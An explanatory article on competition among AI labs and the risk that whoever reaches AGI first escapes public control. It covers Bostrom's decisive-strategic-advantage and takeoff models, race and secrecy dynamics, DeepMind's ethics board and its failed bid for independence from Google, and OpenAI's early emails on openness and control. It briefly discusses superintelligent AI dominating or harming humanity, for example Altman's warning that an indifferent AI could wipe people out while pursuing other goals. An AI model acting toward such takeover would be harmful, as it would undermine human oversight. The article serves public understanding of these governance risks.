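# Competition between AI labs and the risk that one developer reaches AGI first without public oversight

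## The argument that the first developer to reach AGI could escape public control

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Since about 2014, researchers and some executives at those companies have warned that the first to build AGI could gain more power than any public body can check. They have also warned that rivals who believe this will hurry, keep secrets and concentrate control in a few hands. The concern is as much about the people who control AGI as about the AI itself, because even if it did exactly what its owners wanted, they might not be accountable to anyone.

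Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field. How far it is beyond AGI is unknown. A frontier developer, or "lab" for short, is an organization that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Analysts for the California State Assembly say this takes an extraordinarily high amount of computing power. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, in months or in capability. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the organization, whether or not the model is ever released to the public.

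Dario Amodei, who runs the lab Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He writes that the computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people if nothing else slowed them, though Amodei notes that the physical world might. In January 2026, he thought such a system could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

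In December 2026 the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Commentators disagree on the order. On November 26, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth more than a trillion dollars. Eight days later, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google. Positions change within weeks. In early September, Google's best model stood tenth on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Meta had just overtaken it, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). By October 23, Google had a model at 53 points, level with strong models from OpenAI and Anthropic but behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Anthropic's Claude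 Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the best closed models in early December. All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test.

### Five claims

The warning packs together five claims, and each of them could be false.

1. One developer may reach AGI clearly ahead of the rest.
2. That developer could turn its lead into power over everyone else.
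3. Rivals who believe this hurry and hide their work.
4. People outside the labs then cannot see what is happening, or cannot stop it.
5. Some feasible form of oversight would do better.

A person can accept some parts of this argument and reject others. Labs may hurry and work in secret simply because they believe that finishing first is decisive, so a race could do a great deal of harm even if no lead ever turned out to matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that one lab will clearly win, and a 70 percent chance that a clear winner could dominate. That person should put the chance of a lab being able to dominate at about 49 percent, but may still be nearly certain that the labs will cut corners. Someone could also accept the danger but reject public oversight as the remedy, because they think the available overseers would make things worse.

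### Decisive strategic advantage

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of how one project could win outright. It would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. It could then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world democracy rather than a tyranny. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to the book, that whether one project could win this way depends on whether the gap between the leading project and the others is big enough.

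The leading project's advantage depends on its initial lead and on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before another begins. If it lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time without any of them gaining a decisive lead. To estimate realistic leads, Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. The gaps ranged from about one month for putting a person into space to about 60 months for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, with the atomic bomb at about 49 months. Even the shortest of these leads would let a project complete a week-long takeoff before its rival began, but leads of this size would matter very little in a takeoff lasting thirty years.

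The intermediate case is harder. Suppose a project needs twelve months to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader could still win if progress is uneven. In Bostrom's example, the AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and only three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, and the follower reaches the crossover in month 15. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence and the follower has not begun its period of explosive growth. This gap exists because the six-month lead is longer than the three months from crossover to superintelligence. The length of the slow phase makes no difference, because both projects have to go through it.

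The reason to expect a sprint at all is recursive self-improvement: AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. Write *I* for the AI's capability and *c* for the steady effort that people put in. Let the AI add effort equal to *I*, and let the difficulty fall in proportion as capability rises, so that it equals 1/*I*. Then

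d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

While *I* is small, the growth rate is close to *c* × *I*, so growth is exponential, and Bostrom chose *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, *I* equals *c* and the total effort has doubled. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. These results depend almost entirely on the assumption about difficulty. If difficulty stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, growth is still exponential, but the doubling time does not shorten. Bostrom offered the curves as illustrations, granted that nobody knew the real one, and did not exclude a slow takeoff.

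Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's guide, argues that technologies usually spread. A small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it normally sells or leases the tool long before it could conquer anyone with it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and he thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. That gain would be equivalent to a budget of $10 trillion. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, and a developer with a research budget that size would need a gain of about 120-fold to reach the same level. Revenue is only a rough proxy for a research budget, and a 120-fold gain is still enormous, but the objection is weaker than it was in 2014.

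One reader of the guide replied to Christiano that a project would only need to outproduce the parts of the world that matter, such as its armies. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to producing things than to fighting, and that governments would more likely confiscate a dominant firm's assets than let the firm start taking theirs. Grace separately argues that the copies of one AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties control different copies. Control is ordinarily divided this way when a company sells its product, but not when it keeps its best model to itself, so internal deployment matters a great deal to the argument.

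Someone with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Bostrom lists several reasons for such restraint: people dislike staking everything on one gamble, conquest is expensive, and conspirators have to fear each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. This fear would matter less if obedient AI could replace human accomplices.

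*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued from historical cases that a lead could become decisive even without an intelligence explosion. It compared a gradual takeoff to the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. At 100 times the speed, a three-month lead would equal 25 years of industrial-era progress. This calculation leaves out that followers speed up too, so leads measured in months may shrink. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later conceded that a key argument of the original essay had an important flaw, and adjusted the overall view accordingly.

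*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, uses a mathematical model to simulate two competing economies under thousands of different settings. In some runs, the early lead faded because technology spread or capital adjusted slowly. In others, a modest lead grew into extreme dominance even without recursive self-improvement, because wide use of AI produced experience that improved the AI and profits that paid for more hardware. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can fully replace human labor. It also compares whole economies, so it doesn't show whether a single company could escape government control.

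### Hurry and secrecy

Sam Altman wrote in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, that what happens with the first superhuman machine intelligence seemed likely to be very important. He co-founded OpenAI later that year, partly out of fear that Google would build it first. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, goes further, arguing that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that every month of lead will matter.

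Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster and take less care because others may reach AGI first. Suppose a safety problem takes six months to fix. A lab with a three-month lead would lose first place if it stopped to fix the problem, possibly to a lab that will not stop, but a lab with a one-year lead could fix it and stay ahead. A close race therefore makes it less likely that one lab will dominate but more likely that all of them will skimp on safety, while a long lead does the opposite.

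Secrecy is harder to interpret than haste because labs have three different reasons for it. The familiar reason is commercial advantage, since a method is worth most while competitors lack it. Labs also withhold information to prevent misuse, for example when a model could help criminals break into computers. They may also want to avoid interference from regulators and voters, who cannot forbid what they do not know about.

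A developer that keeps secrets from competitors or criminals can still admit an inspector who promises confidentiality. Altman suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do without disclosing how they did it. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, also allows some confidentiality. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, companies may redact parts of their published safety frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. But a developer that keeps secrets to avoid interference would need to keep them from the inspector too.

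Labs can have mixed motives for secrecy. A lab that withholds a model skilled at computer intrusion prevents misuse but also keeps the only copy. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute weighs the risk of concentrated power against the risk of misuse, and rejects both complete openness and complete secrecy. A developer that faces a real enemy may still want to escape supervision. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of spying on the American atomic bomb project, found that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding domestic political oversight than about stopping spies.

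*Thoughts on the weapon of openness* recounts an old argument by Arthur Kantrowitz that secrecy of this sort defeats itself. States may gain at first from secret technology, but they then lose ground because no outsiders check the institutions that are supposed to find internal problems. This may well be true over decades, but it offers little protection if an AI takeoff lasts a year.

### Seeing, judging and stopping

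Public oversight is the ability of people who answer to the public to see what a developer is doing, to judge it and to stop it. Overseers need to know that a model exists, what it can do and what the company uses it for. To judge the developer's work, they need expertise and the right to ask awkward questions. To stop it, they need the authority to delay or forbid a training run or a use, and the means to enforce the order. An agency can't stop dangerous training that it never hears about or has no power to ban.

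This division follows the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines someone as accountable only if they must explain their conduct to a particular body that can question them, pass judgment and expose them to consequences, which can include a veto. Transparency alone is not enough, because there is no guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinize published information. Accountability in this sense mostly works after the fact. If a developer could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that may be too late, so the power to stop the developer has to work in advance.

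A company's own board may be able to see, judge and stop a project without providing public oversight, because its members answer to shareholders or to a founding charter. A secret arrangement with a government is a less obvious case. The atomic bomb project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Bostrom describes a chain of control in which the military directed the scientists, the government directed the military, and the government was ultimately accountable to the voters. But the voters did not know about the bomb until it fell on Hiroshima, so they could not judge the officials who had the power to see, judge and stop the project. The public would be in much the same position if a lab briefed a few members of a government in confidence.

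Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, but he also thought governments might fail to notice such a project in time. Today's frontier labs are much too large to overlook, but it is much harder for outsiders to see which unreleased models a lab has trained and how it uses them.

Government oversight might not disperse power, because an agency strong enough to halt a lab might also be strong enough to commandeer it. Amodei accepts that some government action will be necessary but warns that regulation often backfires, and prefers limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger. Responding to the worry that regulation would hand the lead to another country, Altman said that a little of it would hardly cancel the American head start. In Sytsma's simulations, countermeasures by the economy that had fallen behind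 worked much better while the gap was small, and generally did little once an intelligence explosion was under way. If something similar holds between a lab and the state, a government that waits for firm evidence of danger may get it too late to act.

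## DeepMind and Google: a secret safety board and a failed bid for independence, 2014 to 2021

The founders of DeepMind tried to settle who would control AGI long before anyone could build it. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, started the London company in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and another colleague. Google bought it in January 2014. For the next seven years the founders looked for an arrangement under which Google would pay for their research but could not decide alone what to do with an AGI. Most of what the public knows about this effort comes from leaks and from interviews given years later.

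### The conditions of the sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), who spoke with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for the New York Times, trace his later decision to sell the company to a 2012 auction. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students auctioned their services from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out. Google won at $44 million, about twenty times what DeepMind's first major investor, Peter Thiel, had put into the company. Hassabis saw that rich companies were competing to buy the best researchers, and decided that he had no choice but to sell.

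The founders set two conditions. No one could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google agreed to both and offered $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not agree to the conditions. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who took no part in the negotiations, told the Guardian in 2017 that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best in purely financial terms and DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board.

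The founders gave up money for the board, which is good evidence that they wanted it. But their leverage was greatest while two giant companies were bidding for them, and they lost much of it when they signed.

Google did not confirm the board's existence when it announced the purchase. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site, and outsiders had to guess at its purpose. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered whether the deal was related to the seven robotics companies Google had bought in a single month, one of which held US military contracts, or whether Google wanted a better search engine. They most wanted to know why DeepMind was worried enough to insist on an ethics board.

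### A contract about AGI

In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of the story, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind made, "whenever it may be created". The account of the contract came from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction.

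If the story is right, Google signed an unusual agreement that would have given a board, rather than the owner, the power to stop an AGI project. But the board's control would begin only once DeepMind had an AGI, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. If AI improves gradually, honest people could disagree about the date by years, and an owner with products to sell would have a strong reason to favor a later one. Until then, Google could keep using what DeepMind built. The strength of such a contract therefore depends on how it defines AGI and who it says should apply the definition.

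It is also unclear who controlled the board. Metz and colleagues describe the condition of sale as an independent board. Futurism, which also summarized the 1843 story, described a board controlled by Hassabis and his original team. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (spring 2016) described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople. DeepMind may have had more than one board in mind, or its plans may have changed. The difference matters because a board controlled by the founders would have limited Google's power but not their own.

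### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room just outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. Three people familiar with the meeting described it to Metz and colleagues. Attendees included Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt of Google; Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. Musk had invested in DeepMind to be close to the technology, and lost his stake when Google bought the company.

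Page and Musk both attended the meeting, which was meant to ensure that DeepMind's technology did no harm. They had fallen out a month earlier at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over the digital life of the future.

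At the board's only meeting, DeepMind's founders said that they were pushing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He feared an explosion of disinformation, and he expected the public to accuse Google of stealing its livelihoods as AI replaced jobs. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth and provide a universal basic income. Musk agreed, but Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said that AI would create more jobs than it took away.

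Little came of this because the people who saw a problem had no legal authority over DeepMind, and those in charge were not very worried. The argument witnesses recalled was mostly about jobs and redistribution, although the founders had wanted a board to settle who would oversee an AGI. Within months Musk, angry at the loss of DeepMind, was helping to start a rival lab.

### What the labs told the public

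Five months after the meeting, the Guardian asked Hassabis at a press conference whether DeepMind would release any information about the ethics board. "It's an internal board, so confidential matters are discussed on that," he said. He added that DeepMind had convened the board and that it was "progressing very well", that its purpose so far was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. According to a later account by Metz and colleagues, the board had already held its only meeting. Members may have kept in touch, but his answer gave little indication that the board was nearly defunct.

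DeepMind refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. In the spring of 2016 Hassabis said that the names would probably come out "shortly", according to *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*. They were still secret in January 2017, when a spokesperson told the Guardian that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI and that it took a long time to teach them enough about the field. It is odd to call a board both internal and independent, and without a list of members the public could not judge how independent it was.

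DeepMind was also guarded about its work. When MIT Technology Review profiled Hassabis in 2014, its writer could not tell whether his reluctance to discuss applications was coyness or a sign that the research was at an early stage, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The difference mattered to outsiders because a lab that is hiding applications may need an overseer more urgently than one that has none.

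Much of the wider discussion of AI risk also took place in private. In January 2015, Musk spoke about an intelligence explosion at a closed-door conference in Puerto Rico (McMillan, 2015, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, Wired). Hassabis announced another gathering for early 2016 in New York, where leading researchers would debate the ethics of their work. Android Authority noted that there was no official list of participants. *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) records that the meeting took place under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it.

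Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, had proposed the New York meeting, so the private format was not unique to DeepMind. Facebook's leaders differed from DeepMind's mainly in how they saw the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had refused the DeepMind founders' conditions during the bidding. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) reports that Zuckerberg thought Musk was being alarmist when he warned that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". Had Facebook bought DeepMind, there would probably have been no ethics board at all.

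Bostrom gave a fair defense of DeepMind's slowness. He told the Guardian that a board concerned with long-term questions should above all do its work well, and that speed mattered less. He could not think of another small group that had sold itself to a large company and set up a mechanism to make the buyer use its inventions ethically. His defense doesn't explain why the board members' names had to be secret, since a list of names would not reveal any research.

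A better argument for withholding the names is that publicity can destroy a board. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* recounts how Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and named its members, then shut it down a week later after heavy resistance to some of them. Still, the Texan startup Lucid.AI had a six-person ethics board whose members were public.

In 2016 Hassabis was working to convene a second ethics board that several computing companies would share, and later that year DeepMind joined Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft in founding the Partnership on AI. Suleyman said that the partnership would complement the internal board, not replace it. By January 2017 the partnership had done little. Hassabis had hoped for something larger, a single joint project to build AGI. In a 2026 podcast with his biographer, The Economist said that he instead ended up in a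 commercial and geopolitical contest he never expected.

### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, the founders shifted their focus from advice to ownership. They tried to reduce Google's control over the company in an effort called Project Mario. Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Mallaby had three years of unusual access to Hassabis, so the account may be closer to Hassabis's version than to Google's.

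The founders proposed a "3-3-3" board, with nine seats in three equal groups, so any group would need at least two votes from outside it to reach a majority. Google owned DeepMind outright, so even a third of the seats would have given it much less control than it had. By the summer of 2016 there was a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal and is usually not binding until lawyers turn it into contracts.

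Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected. Google's executives had said repeatedly that the company's future lay in AI, and DeepMind's founders were asking Google to loosen its control of a lab it had spent heavily on. When the talks collapsed, Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after all the money it had put in, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

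Mallaby describes a plan to fund DeepMind with $5 billion from outside Google, of which Hoffman, who had attended the meeting at SpaceX, pledged $1 billion. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, or around $660 million. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years, and Hoffman's share alone about eighteen months. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because DeepMind's losses were rising and it relied on Google for computing power. Even so, outside funding would have let the founders plausibly threaten to leave, which they had not been able to do since 2014.

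Metz and colleagues report that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google met that threat by raising the salaries and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. Even if the founders were sincere, their bargaining power depended on DeepMind's researchers being willing to leave together, and Google could make leaving more expensive for each of them.

The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". British law has no such category, so its meaning would have depended on the rules Google accepted. The Wall Street Journal later reported that one idea was to use a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. A nonprofit structure is appealing because it has no shareholders who can overrule the board for the sake of profit. For the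 same reason, a company that has paid $650 million and covered years of losses is unlikely to agree to one.

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives, the Advanced Technology Review Council, would review DeepMind's research and its uses. The public found out in May from a Wall Street Journal story, which Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and had both operational autonomy and its parent's full support. That may well have been true of the daily research, but the founders had wanted a say that Google could not take back.

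### Ownership or rivalry

One explanation for these outcomes is that Google held the legal power, while everyone else had only promises or influence. Both the 3-3-3 board and the new kind of company needed Google's consent. Board seats alone would not have been enough, because under British law shareholders can normally remove a company's directors by a simple majority vote. The only arrangement that may have bound Google was the pre-sale agreement, which covered an AGI that did not yet exist.

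The other explanation is that the board had the wrong members. Musk had lost his stake in DeepMind and had quarreled with Page, and by the end of 2015 both he and Hoffman were backing OpenAI. Members of a lab's ethics board learn what the lab is doing and what its staff worry about, which no company wants to share with a competitor. Giving the board real power would have made the problem worse, since a rival could have used a safety objection to hold DeepMind back.

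DeepMind ran something close to an experiment that helps separate the two. In 2016 it set up a panel of public figures, such as Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, to review its health business, which worked with British hospitals. DeepMind did not pay the members, and Suleyman promised that they could speak publicly about what they found. None of them was building a competing AI. The panel obtained advice on whether DeepMind Health had broken the law, and was ready to publish it whatever it concluded. The advice was that DeepMind Health had not broken the law. Britain's data protection regulator later took the same view, while noting serious failings at the Royal Free, a hospital trust that worked with DeepMind. The University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, an account from inside the panel, also credits the panel with transforming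 how the business dealt with clinical evidence and involved patients.

The panel lasted two and a half years, until a reorganization moved the applied work into Google Health and the research back into DeepMind. Neither group used an equivalent approach again. The panel was independent and public and had no rivals on it, so its disappearance is fairly strong evidence that ownership was the deeper problem, although reviewing a health business is a much smaller task than overseeing AGI.

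Rivalry helps to explain why the first board fell apart after a single meeting, but not why nobody replaced Musk and Hoffman with people who had no stake in AI. Part of the reason may be that such people were hard to find. In 2015 many of the people who knew enough to question DeepMind closely wanted to build or fund AI themselves. DeepMind said that people without such interests needed long lessons first, and DeepMind would have been teaching them. In 2021 Google avoided the problem of rivals by relying mostly on its own executives, but this meant the oversight was no longer independent.

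Internal committees can be useful. Schuett credits DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structures of proteins. But the founders had wanted protection in case Google chose to do something they had banned, as it did with military use in 2026. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* recounts that Alex Turner, a researcher at the company, resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for essentially anything, including autonomous weapons.

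After the talks failed, the founders' main remaining safeguard was Hassabis's personal standing inside Google, which grew at first. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of the merged unit to become chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to influence what was to come, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Several engineers told Fortune that they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having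 an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Hassabis now asks for a standards body within the US government to oversee the frontier labs.

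## The founding of OpenAI as a rival to Google, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI started as an attempt to stop Google from being the first to build AGI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit lab that would share its work with everyone. By May 2026 it was a company worth $852 billion, and Musk had sued it. The lawsuit made many of the founders' early emails public, so outsiders can follow their thinking about control of AGI far more closely than DeepMind's. The record is still partial, since both sides had reason to release the messages that helped them and some of the emails refer to phone calls that left no transcript.

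### A call for regulation and a plan for a lab

In early 2015 Altman published two blog posts about AI that surpasses humans. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an AI indifferent to people was more likely than a malevolent one to wipe them out, which it might do while pursuing some other goal, perhaps to take the resources they were using. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people barely noticed.

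In the follow-up post, Altman asked every government to regulate superhuman AI. He wanted the United States to create a new agency because he thought the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. Companies would periodically show the agency what their systems could do, without revealing their methods. The agency would also look around the world for signs that some group was training a superhuman AI or already getting help from one. Past a certain point, it could require developers to work on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would catch anything except honest mistakes.

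One of Altman's proposals would have required the first superhuman AI to operate under rules that forbade it to harm humanity. It would detect other such AIs under development but do nothing about them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. A developer that obeyed these rules would gain very little by finishing first, so it would have much less reason to race. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build the rules into a machine.

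On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails released in court and by OpenAI.

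In his email, Altman leaves out the possibility that governments might still slow AI or supervise everyone who builds it, even if nobody can stop it. He had recommended this a few months earlier. He promised that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", but in June he advised holding back a "regulation letter" until the lab was under way, when he thought more people would be willing to support it. The published emails do not mention the letter again.

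The June email also proposed that a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all," seven weeks before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX, so he had already agreed to help set up a competitor when he attended that meeting.

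By November, Altman was proposing a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. This was a stricter safeguard than any DeepMind's founders had got from Google after the sale. But it left the decision to a few private individuals who had chosen one another, and nobody who answered to the public could see what they were doing or overrule them.

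### How open OpenAI meant to be

At the launch in December 2015, Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that OpenAI might well surpass human intelligence, but that its work would be open source and "available to everyone." Levy asked whether this would help a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and can together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would restrain a bad actor in the same way. He said nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

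The interview appears in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander wrote within days of the launch. Alexander thought the founders were worried about the wrong threat. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because he skips the testing. Dr. Good's best hope is that the ablest researchers join him and give him a big enough lead to finish testing before Dr. Amoral catches up. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that lead disappears, and the most careless person with enough computers determines how soon an AI is switched on. If testing takes two years, Dr. Amoral can download the plans on the first day and switch on an untested AI two years before Dr. Good is ready.

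Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it. Many AIs would then have similar abilities, and it would matter a great deal who owned them. But if AI went from the level of a cow to far beyond human in a month, giving everyone a copy would achieve nothing, because people would soon lose control of events. The dispute therefore depended on how fast AI would improve and how hard it would be to control, and in 2015 nobody had good evidence on either.

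On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted sent Musk a link to the essay and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour but offered no counterargument. He wrote that publishing everything would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI, if a hard takeoff was possible and safe AI was harder to build. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied only "Yup".

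About three weeks after Altman promised the public everything, OpenAI's leaders privately held a much narrower view of what they owed it. They also had not told the public that they valued openness partly because it attracted researchers. The emails are weaker evidence that they meant to deceive anyone. Altman's June plan had already mentioned an "ongoing conversation" about what to publish. Sutskever's reason for secrecy was safety, and he still wanted to share the benefits. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an answer to a Wired fact checker saying that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the long term.

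Two years later, in January 2018, Andrej Karpathy made a commercial argument for secrecy. Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI could not afford to compete seriously with Google. He added that continuing to publish might make things worse, because Google could copy each advance at once and run it on far more computers. Although Sutskever wanted to keep research from a reckless stranger and Karpathy wanted to keep it from Google, a lab that took either man's advice would look the same from outside. In their emails, neither man considered the arrangement in Altman's blog post, in which a lab keeps its methods secret but shows a regulator what its systems can do.

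### The dispute over who would control AGI

Competing with Google cost much more than the founders had planned for. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, and that the smallest computing cluster that could keep a lab competitive was 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he asked to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and listed an "overwhelming hardware advantage" among the things OpenAI needed. He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, but a nonprofit funded by donations was unlikely to raise that much. Brockman sketched a path for Musk in which OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018 and then a "government project", which he marked "when: ??".

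The founders then had to decide who would control the company. Brockman understood that Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the shares and would not negotiate much. On September 13 Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. He said he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people and his share of the seats fell to about a quarter. He added that boards of sensible people almost never split over a single vote.

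Musk wanted each new director to need approval from all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two directors could block an appointment, and Musk would have appointed four of the seven. He may have fully intended to let his control lapse, but his appointees could have prevented that.

A week later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could build a different one. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge,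 while saying that he hated the job. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to quit. They disagreed, because they thought that once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual in it. At about the same time, DeepMind's founders were finding that a threat to leave achieved little.

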